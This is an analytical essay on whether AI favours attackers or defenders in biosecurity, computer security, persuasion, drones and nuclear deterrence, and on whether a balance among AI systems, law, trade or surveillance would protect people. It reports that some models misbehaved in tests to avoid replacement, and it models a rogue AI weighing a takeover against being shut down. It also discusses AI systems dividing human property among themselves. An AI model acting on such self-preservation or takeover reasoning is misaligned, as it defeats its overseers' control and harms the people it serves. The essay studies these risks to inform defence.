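The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in 2019 that automatic flaw finding would eventually favor defenders, because developers could use it before releasing a program, but that old software would be vulnerable in the meantime. The evidence since then fits his argument quite well. It fits less well with Zuckerberg's hope that people would use superhuman hacking skill for repairs. Anthropic and Glasswing's partners have that skill or something close to it, but repairs are still far behind.

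People who expect a dangerous transition disagree about what to do. Roth doubts that better detection can close the gap, and wants organizations to remove every feature, account and connection they cannot justify keeping. CISA and Haigh put more weight on ordinary precautions. Haigh says that the tools to protect Britain from AI attacks "already exist", and that only the urgency is new. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

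More AI defenders would find flaws and write fixes faster, but they can't make owners install the fixes. A factory controller bought in 2020 might still be running in 2040, and replacing it early would be expensive. Haigh advises owners to take any internet-connected system offline if they cannot patch or monitor it, which is cheaper than replacing it.

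## Attack and defense in biology, persuasion and physical force

A factory can disconnect computers it cannot repair, but people cannot stop breathing the air around them. Amodei worries most about biology. He thinks computer attacks are much less likely than biological ones to kill people on a large scale, and he sees at least some hope that defense against computer attacks can keep up.

### Why defense starts behind in biology

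A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every four days reaches 3,200 cases after 20 days and more than three million after 60. The first Covid vaccine was authorized about eleven months after the virus's genome was published in 2020, and fully vaccinating half of Americans took nearly eight more months. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of seeing the genome, so AI that designs vaccines faster would shorten the step that was already quickest. Testing, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time, much as installing fixes does in computer security.

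Amodei argues that people have been fairly safe from deliberate outbreaks so far partly because the few who have the skill to cause one rarely want to. He fears that AI could give that skill to people who do want to. He thinks the best objection is that such people may lack the patience for months of work, or may not want a weapon that could infect them too. He calls this flimsy protection because, even if the motive is extremely rare, one person who has it is enough.

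A rogue AI has no body, so to do laboratory work it would need an automated laboratory or people willing to follow its instructions, perhaps without knowing their purpose. Evidence on how much AI helps unskilled people in a laboratory therefore applies to rogue systems as well as to terrorists.

### How much AI helps beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn a series of techniques using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

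Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

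Hong and colleagues had assumed that 19 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into experts, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled the chance of success. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's own measurements from the same period suggested AI might double or triple that chance in several relevant areas. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so completing a whole project would be harder than completing the trial's tasks.

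A later analysis makes the trial's results less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compared participants' AI conversations with their lab notebooks for one task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, which suggested that they lacked hands-on skill. But only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the lab work itself may have been as high as 41 percent. AI models had often given the others wrong advice, and the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues checked no longer made several of those mistakes.

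Better advice does not necessarily improve laboratory work, and no comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by late 2026. Hong's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, so results from such trials will usually cover models that developers have already replaced.

AI makes a bigger difference to biology done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 percent, according to the blog essay *Novice Uplift?* (2026). But the models often did better alone than the beginners using them did, which suggests that the beginners limited the models' performance. A rogue AI would not have that limitation in the parts of the work that require no physical labor.

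Forecasters expected that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold gain from AI, people would be about twice as likely to cause an outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The gain from mid-2025 models was well short of that.

### Screening orders for DNA

AI can make a design, but someone still has to turn it into physical material. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each sequence against lists of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. In the story of the runaway data center system, the AI that vets the laboratory's customers does this.

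Until late 2026, such checks were voluntary in the United States. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order that contained part of the 1918 influenza virus. In June 2026 he joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

A US government policy published on November 5 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It takes effect in stages over 340 days. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy as a step forward but noted that it does not cover privately funded work or machines already in use, and that the agency enforcing it is not guaranteed enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins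 University also pointed out that making DNA from scratch is only one way to modify an organism.

Only Congress can extend the DNA screening rules beyond federal grantees to everyone else in the United States, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative urges in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* About a third of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, ChinaTalk reports, and one careless supplier anywhere can undo the others' screening. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty.

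More AI systems would help suppliers check orders faster and recognize unfamiliar designs. But these systems wouldn't help at a supplier that doesn't check its orders, so how many suppliers check matters more here than how good the AI is.

### Defenses that work against any airborne disease

Screening reduces the number of attempts. Other defenses would limit the harm after a release, and they do not depend on knowing which pathogen to expect.

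Laboratories can look for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a city's wastewater and searching for anything that is growing quickly. Suppose this method can detect a pathogen once one person in 1,000 is infected. In a city of five million, the outbreak that started with 100 cases and doubled every four days would reach that level after about 23 days. A system ten times as sensitive would detect it after about nine days. SecureBio, the nonprofit that reanalyzed Hong's trial with RAND, has run such a network in the United States, but most of the world still has little coverage.

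Respirators and cleaner air slow the spread of disease directly. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If cleaner air cut transmission by 40 percent and respirators halved what remained, each would infect 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure alone would be enough. With both measures, a disease twice as infectious would still grow, at 1.8 infections per case, but more slowly than without them.

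Slower growth also allows more time to develop vaccines. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, aims to have one ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases kept doubling every four days, an outbreak that started with 100 cases would pass three billion in that time. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only about 3,200. But the United States, which paid for much of the early work on mRNA vaccines, has been moving away from them. In August 2025 its health department began to wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million.

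Far-ultraviolet lamps use a germicidal light that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine in occupied rooms. In a 2022 experiment in Britain, they cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98 percent. The effect in ordinary buildings may be much smaller. A trial of a different kind of ultraviolet device in Australian care homes found no clear reduction in infections in its main comparison, perhaps because residents also caught diseases in rooms without the devices.

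Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in 2022 that early detection, good protective equipment and germicidal light could protect a society even if thousands of people were able to start a pandemic. If he is right, defense could eventually have the advantage in biology. An attacker can much more easily change a pathogen to evade a vaccine than to pass through a good filter.

The costs look manageable. A reusable respirator with filters costs roughly $40, so buying one for each of the roughly 55 million essential workers in the United States would cost $2.2 billion. Lamps are harder to price, but if one $500 lamp covered 30 square meters, lighting all nine billion square meters of American commercial buildings would cost about $150 billion, around 3 percent of what Congress spent on Covid relief. These rough figures leave out installation, maintenance and fitting the respirators, but even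 if the true costs were several times higher, they would be small next to the cost of a pandemic.

Esvelt's defenses do much less against diseases that spread through food, water or insects, and the respirators work only if people wear them. These defenses require little from AI, so the main obstacle is getting governments to pay for equipment they may never need. Amodei expects defense to remain weak until technology improves, and relies mainly on prevention for now.

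### Persuasion

A rogue AI that could persuade people to serve it would not need its own weapons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included researchers from Oxford and AISI, provides the best measurement so far of how persuasive AI is. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table compares their average change in rating with that of people who had a neutral chat.

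| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the average AI result once the researchers allowed for chance. In another experiment, compared with a neutral chat, AI got people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, and professional canvassers got them to give about 7 pence more.

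AI seems to have won because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information. That favors a dishonest AI, which can invent claims, although an honest one can find plenty of true claims on most subjects.

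Researchers still disagree about whether tailoring arguments to each listener makes them much more persuasive, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Amodei worries about an AI agent that has known someone for years and gradually shapes all their opinions, which persuasion studies have not tested.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI trying to win over a country would have to keep talking to people, but it would need to persuade an engineer only once to get a file copied.

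A rogue system that approaches people for help also creates witnesses. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to help it and one in 100 would report it. The system would have to approach 1,000 people on average to find one helper, and about ten of them would report it. A system that already works with people as a trusted assistant would face less suspicion.

AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and that the effect lasted at least two months. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that other experiments have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories. Warnings seem less effective than corrections, since studies have not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

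The most relevant experiment for a balance among AI systems would give the listener an AI adviser to check claims during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, since their participants faced the persuader alone. If advisers work, their developers will gain influence too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equally good AI, the few companies that build it can decide which positions it will argue for.

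### Drones in Ukraine

Drones in the war in Ukraine have helped attackers in some ways and defenders in others. Along the front, cheap drones provide constant surveillance and can destroy most vehicles that move in the open, so attackers take heavy losses when they advance. Partly for that reason, Russian forces took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. But long-range drones have let Russia attack cities far behind the front every night.

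Each of those long-range drones costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, while an American Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. A defender that used only Patriots would run out of money long before the attacker did. Ukraine also relies on jamming, guns and, increasingly, small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If an interceptor drone costs $2,500 and hits half the time, shooting down a $35,000 attack drone costs $5,000 on average, about a seventh of its price. Interceptor drones can therefore shift the cost advantage to the defender, though this calculation leaves out the radars and crews that Ukraine needs around every city.

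By its own count, Ukraine stopped 747 of the 810 drones that Russia launched on one night in September 2025, or 92 percent, though many of the drones were probably decoys. A country can survive 8 percent of the drones getting through when each carries a small explosive charge.

AI will probably help both attackers and defenders. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so it doesn't stop a drone that steers itself. An interceptor that aims itself needs fewer skilled operators. Amodei warns that millions or billions of armed drones controlled by powerful AI could be an unbeatable army, and that AI research could make one country's drones far better than everyone else's. He is mainly thinking of governments. A rogue AI would first need factories or control of drones that someone else had built. If an army ran all its drones on one AI model, they would be easier to take over.

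### Nuclear weapons and deterring a rogue AI

A defense that stops 92 percent of an attack is nearly useless against nuclear weapons. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of hitting and failures were independent, firing four at each warhead would stop about 96 percent of the warheads targeted. But the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, and Russia deploys about 1,700 long-range warheads.

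Nuclear states therefore rely on the threat of retaliation, which limits what an AI lead can achieve. A state with far better AI could beat a nuclear rival in computer security, persuasion and drones, and still not dare to try to conquer it. This limit would disappear if AI made hidden submarines easy to find, or let an attacker disable the systems that pass on the order to retaliate.

The threat of retaliation deters states because they have cities to lose in known locations, whereas a rogue AI may have no known location. But deterrence depends on how an attacker compares its prospects with and without an attack, so people can influence it in other ways. Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 1, being shut down after a failed attempt at 0, and continuing to obey at *s*. If its chance of success is *p*, attempting a takeover looks better to it when *p* is greater than *s*. A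 system that expects its developer to replace it soon might put *s* at 0.05, and would then attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 5 percent.

People can lower *p* with better security and monitoring, which work whatever the system wants. They can also raise *s* by giving the system a better future if it behaves. In 2025 Anthropic promised not to delete the parameters of its publicly released models, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests to avoid being replaced. If such a promise raised *s* to 0.3, the system would need a 30 percent chance of success before it tried.

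That depends on the system believing the promise and caring about its own survival. A system that wanted a particular outcome in the world might not care what happened to its parameters, and nobody can yet measure with any confidence what a model values. Rewards could also backfire if systems learned that seeming dangerous brought better offers. Punishment might work against copies of one model that share an aim, because a developer that caught one could shut down all the copies on its own machines. However, copies that had escaped would survive.

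### The fields compared

The table gives a judgment for each field as of late 2026.

| Field | Who has the advantage now | What AI adds to attack | What AI adds to defense | What would reverse it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, though few have the skill | Expert guidance for beginners | Better screening, earlier detection, faster vaccine design | Clean indoor air, respirators and fast vaccines | High on who leads, low on how much AI has changed |
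| Computer security | Attackers on old or unwatched systems, defenders on well-run ones | Cheap attacks on many targets at once | Finding and fixing flaws before release | Fast installation of fixes and software with fewer flaws | Moderate |
| Persuasion | Unclear when both sides have AI | More claims, true or false | Quick corrections and personal advisers | Evidence that advisers work, or fail | Low |
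| Drones and ground forces | Defenders at the front, attackers against distant cities | Drones that jamming cannot stop | Cheap interceptors that aim themselves | A large lead in production or design | Moderate now, low for later |
| Nuclear weapons | Attackers, held back by fear of retaliation | Finding submarines, disabling command systems | Better warning and more secure command systems | Interceptors much cheaper than warheads | High |

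Barten and Martin made a similar table in 2025 and described its ratings as speculative. They rated biology strongly offense-dominant and computer security moderately so, and were unsure about persuasion and physical defense. The evidence since then mostly supports their ratings. However, a single rating for computer security doesn't distinguish a company that installs fixes within a day from one that takes months. They also asked whether defensive AI could reliably counter manipulation, and nobody has answered that yet.

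They gave physical force a single rating, "context dependent", which covers two very different situations. Cheap interceptors might give defenders the advantage against drones within a few years, but no similar shift is foreseeable for nuclear weapons.

Barten and Martin suggested that AI might help develop vaccines that spread from person to person. Such a vaccine would take away the attacker's main advantage, but it would also reach people without their consent, and Barten and Martin doubted whether the public or the law would accept that. Respirators and cleaner air avoid this problem and need no scientific breakthrough.

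## Whether a balance among AI systems would protect people

Even if defenders succeed in every domain and no AI system ever dominates the others, people could still do badly, because powerful rivals can keep the peace among themselves by dividing up what belongs to someone weaker.

Poland's neighbors divided it among themselves to preserve a balance of power. In the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared how much Russia would gain. Frederick the Great of Prussia proposed that all three powers take land from Poland instead. In 1772 they took nearly a third of it, in shares meant to keep any of them from gaining an advantage, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. The balance among the three survived, and Poland did not return as a state until 1918.

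Rivalry among AI systems protects people only as long as the rivals don't agree on how to divide what people own. Suppose two groups of AI systems each hold 45 percent of the world's resources and people hold 10 percent. If one group seizes everything people own, it leads the other by 55 to 45, so the other has good reason to stop it. If each group takes half, both hold 50 percent and neither falls behind.

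Belgium and Switzerland did better. In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia all promised to respect Belgium's neutrality, largely because none of them would let another control it. When Germany broke the promise in 1914, Britain went to war, and Belgium recovered its independence after Germany lost. France occupied Switzerland in 1798, when French armies were overrunning their neighbors, but in 1815 the great powers recognized Swiss neutrality. In the Second World War Germany and its allies surrounded Switzerland but did not invade. Germany wanted to use Swiss railways and banks, and the Swiss army was ready to blow up the Alpine tunnels.

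The Swiss had something their neighbors needed and could destroy it if anyone invaded. People are in a similar position for now, because AI systems still need their labor. Once robots could do that work, people would be more like the Poles, whose neighbors partitioned their country. AI systems could easily divide land, power plants and data centers among themselves. People might be worse off than the Poles, because Poland's new rulers at least needed farmers, taxpayers and soldiers.

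### Bargains that leave people out

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because people cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* similarly argues that systems with conflicting goals would still ally against people.

Yudkowsky's reason applies to bargains that depend on reading the other side's code. People often reach agreements with others whose minds they cannot read, relying on courts, deposits and the prospect of future business. Whether superintelligences would make such agreements with people depends on what people could offer or threaten. Bostrom tells a parable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that other pairs of species could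 also serve as comparisons. In some of those pairs, each species gives the other something it needs.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how a bargain between AI systems might leave people out. In one of his stories, software organizations that trade on their own behalf win public support by building free houses and farms. Three of them later start covering the earth with factories. To avoid a war, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and people eventually run out of farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

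His slower stories do not depend on such a treaty. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Customers get cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

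In each version of Critch's scenario, competition pushes toward the same result, whether companies automate managers or engineers first, and whether banks fall behind or automate too. Countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that don't. Critch argues that fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not help much unless people also reduced the pressure to compete.

One objection is that a company with aligned AI could automate everything, trade just as fast, and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. Shareholders need oxygen too, so they would presumably vote for rules to protect it. This seems right about Critch's stories, which depend on misalignment as well as competition, because the companies' real aims are opaque products of training that nobody chose. But aligned companies would answer only to their owners, and most people own few shares or none.

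### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without people's work. They think the second reason matters more than most people realize, since nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

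AI that can do nearly all work would remove that dependence on human workers. It would also weaken people's deliberate control, because a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people in charge of every decision to lose to faster rivals. Employers also have an incentive to replace people because some taxes and safety rules apply to human workers but not to AI, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take.

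Suppose output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while wages fall from 60 to 10 percent of it. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, so workers can buy more of whatever AI has made cheap. But the supply of land is fixed, so if everyone spends the same fraction of their income on it, the share workers can afford falls from 60 to 10 percent. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer but decide less and less, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

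Governments would change too. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate people or let them vote, and AI police would not refuse its orders. Harmful ideologies have been limited by the damage they do to the communities that hold them, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that ruined its human followers.

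Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would come to depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. They expect failures in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers would use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

The comparison with oil states is useful but doesn't settle the question. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one, but it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work. Also, if office workers lost their jobs years before AI could replace police and soldiers, voters would have time to act while the state still needed people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress, and mass unemployment is one of the likelier causes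 of an interruption.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that raising the share of aligned AI systems would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because disempowerment could happen even if every system did what it was asked. If they are right, a balance of power could stop every rogue system and still fail to protect people. Whether people were protected would depend on who owned the obedient systems and whether the owners could agree to limit competition.

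### Law that AI systems also need

Hanson thinks people should rely on law more than on AI systems' goodwill. In a 2009 blog post, he compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need a country that respects their property. He argued that people could have a long and prosperous future, however strange the robots' world became, if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people.

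On this view, the law could protect people even if no AI system cared about them, provided the strongest systems needed the law themselves. Robbing people would set a precedent that weaker AI systems had reason to fear. It would also be complicated if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies.

The main objection is that AI systems could keep legal protections for themselves while denying them to people. American settlers had strong property rights among themselves, but in 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that private buyers could not acquire valid title to land directly from Native Americans. That left the government as the only lawful buyer, so it could pay less. People and AI systems would be at least as easy to tell apart as settlers and Native Americans, and weaker AI systems might not see a rule that excluded only people as much of a threat to themselves. Property rights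 also wouldn't stop people's share of wealth from shrinking if AI systems saved a larger fraction of their income than people did.

### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Salib and philosopher Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that corporations have, so that they could make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them. They start from present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company that discovers its AI has somewhat different goals will want to replace or retrain it, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. The table lists the AI's payoff first and people's second.

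| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted. In effect, people would give an obedient AI part of the 5,000 they could otherwise take. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it would rather fight. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone, so the AI's share of the 5,000 has to be between 1,000 and 2,000. But if a successful attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, people can give away at most 999, and no offer works. The AI would also doubt the promise, because people would gain by breaking it.

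A contract not to attack would be no better, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that trades a vaccine design for computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 units per trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001 units, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

| | People attack | People trade |
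|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Trade is now the best outcome for both sides, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Peace therefore depends on what each side expects. If future trade is worth 10,000, a side does better by trading when the chance that the other side will trade is above one in six. If it is worth 6,000, the chance has to be above one in two.

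The model also ignores the chance that future trades won't happen. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later trades less would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but if later trades are discounted heavily enough, no number of them is enough. With a 0.1 percent chance after each trade that trading would stop for good, for example, the expected total gain from trade could never exceed 3,000, and attacking would yield more. An AI that expected its developer to replace it would face this kind of risk, which Salib and Goldstein's proposal is partly meant to remove.

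They admit that the argument fails if people have nothing to sell, but they expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300 than spending $500 of her time. An AI with too few chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for more valuable work. But if electricity were the scarce resource, people would be competing with the AI for it, and the AI would have an incentive to take over power production and "let humans starve in the dark."

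Evidence about trade among people gives the idea some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But trade can give countries more to lose from war without preventing it. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

The model is least helpful about a world with many AI systems, because it treats them all as one player. In the model, an attacker loses its only trading partner, but twenty AI systems that seized people's property could keep trading with one another and would lose only what people had been selling them. But AI systems that earned their income from people would have a reason to defend those people against the other systems, much as Britain had a reason to defend Belgium.

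Because Salib and Goldstein assume that the AI is misaligned, their proposal doesn't require most AI systems to serve people. It does require honest courts and police, and any AI systems running them would have to be loyal to the law. The proposal could speed up the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues, since AI systems with property rights could build up their own wealth.

Salib and Goldstein also mention that people could build a system, similar to the charges in the Swiss tunnels, that would destroy resources valuable to AI if AI took over. Critch describes the danger of such devices in another of his stories, in which two countries set up automatic retaliation systems, and one malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone.

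### People's own AI agents

Most supporters of a balance expect people to be protected because most AI systems will work for them. Someone who can't follow a negotiation between superintelligences could have her own AI negotiate for her, as lawyers do now. If people can trust their agents, this answers Yudkowsky's point that humans could not take part in such bargains.

AI systems that serve people might not need a majority of power to protect them. Suppose these systems hold 20 percent of the power and two hostile groups hold 40 percent each. Suppose also that any two of the three can defeat the third, and that the winners divide everything in proportion to their strength. A hostile group would get 50 percent by joining the other hostile group, but 67 percent by joining the systems that serve people. It should therefore prefer the weaker partner, and people would end up with a third of everything.

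The alliance might not last, however, because the hostile group would then be twice as strong as the people's agents. Poland signed an alliance with Prussia in 1790. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it took its own share of Polish land.

People's AI agents would form a single bloc only if their owners acted together. In 1792, a group of Polish nobles who opposed their country's new constitution asked Russia to intervene, and the Russian army invaded to support them. Some companies or governments might accept a hostile AI group's help against their human rivals, and the AI systems that obeyed them would carry out the deal.

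## Whether defense requires central surveillance and control

Putting one authority in charge of everyone's AI systems could make them act together, but it would also give that authority the kind of power that a balance should prevent anyone from having. The choice is hardest when a single attack could be catastrophic. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that once a recipe for a rogue AI is public, one or a few genocidal people could use it. A measure that catches every such person would have to cover nearly everyone.

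### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a world in which some future technology would ruin civilization by default. People could stop inventing dangerous things, change the motives of those who might use them, police individuals far more closely, or create a world authority that can overrule states. He thinks giving up technology altogether would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones.

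Changing people's motives would do little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk from them by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. If the number required could be anything from one to 100,000, with each power of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only when the number required falls between the old and new totals. That interval covers about 0.3 of the five powers of ten, so the chance is about 6 percent.

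With preventive policing, a state could stop almost anyone who began preparing a mass killing, including people who do not fear punishment. Bostrom illustrates this with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby, and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station. An officer there can question the wearer through the tag, or send the police or a drone.

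Bostrom calculates that if monitoring everyone cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 percent of world output, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, officers would have to review about 8.2 million recordings a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 170,000 full-time officers, which is affordable. But if 1,000 people in the world were preparing an attack, there would be about 8,200 innocent suspects for each guilty one. Bostrom thinks that after attacks had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

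Policing individuals does not restrain states, so Bostrom's other remedy is a global institution that could force every state to comply on the most dangerous matters. It could order all states to give up a weapon and then inspect them, or keep its own arsenal in case one cheated. It would also have to deal with any state that refused to monitor its citizens to protect their privacy, since a single unwatched laboratory could endanger everyone else. Bostrom says that, in theory, a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also suffice. Either arrangement would be a singleton, at least for the most dangerous technologies.

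Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show a better way. He also thinks that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread in days. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could easily put it to full use. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent parties before anyone can see a recording.

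He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", only that protection against every such technology would require it. In practice, he suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking key materials in biology, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff and protecting whistleblowers.

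*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That lowers the risk, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people. A more serious problem is that the tags are poorly suited to detecting rogue AI. They would show a person following an AI system's instructions in a laboratory, but not the system copying itself between data centers. An AI that could read eight billion people's tags would also be a very valuable target for a rogue system, or might itself go rogue.

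Byrnes, who expects supervised AGIs to lose to rogue ones in many scenarios, ends with options just as drastic. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. They could build friendly AGIs that defend humanity without accepting correction, so nobody could stop one that turned out to be mistaken. Or they could build a massive defense against all AGIs after one caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, partly because a small mistake could be disastrous.

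### Defense without a central controller

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a decentralized alternative in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defense easier, especially ones that work without anyone in charge, because people then rely less on a powerful authority to protect them. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free and decentralized.

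Buterin divides these technologies into four fields:

1. Large-scale physical defense, such as local power and food supplies that keep a region going when others fail.
2. Defense against disease, such as the clean air and early detection that would also slow a deliberate outbreak.
3. Computer security, including *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else.
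4. Defense against false information. On the social network X, for example, a correction appears under a post only if users who usually disagree with one another both rate it helpful, so no moderator has to decide what is true.

Buterin also ran nine polls on Twitter, now X. In each, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by a single group, whether a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not a random sample, but the result suggests central control would be unpopular even among technology enthusiasts.

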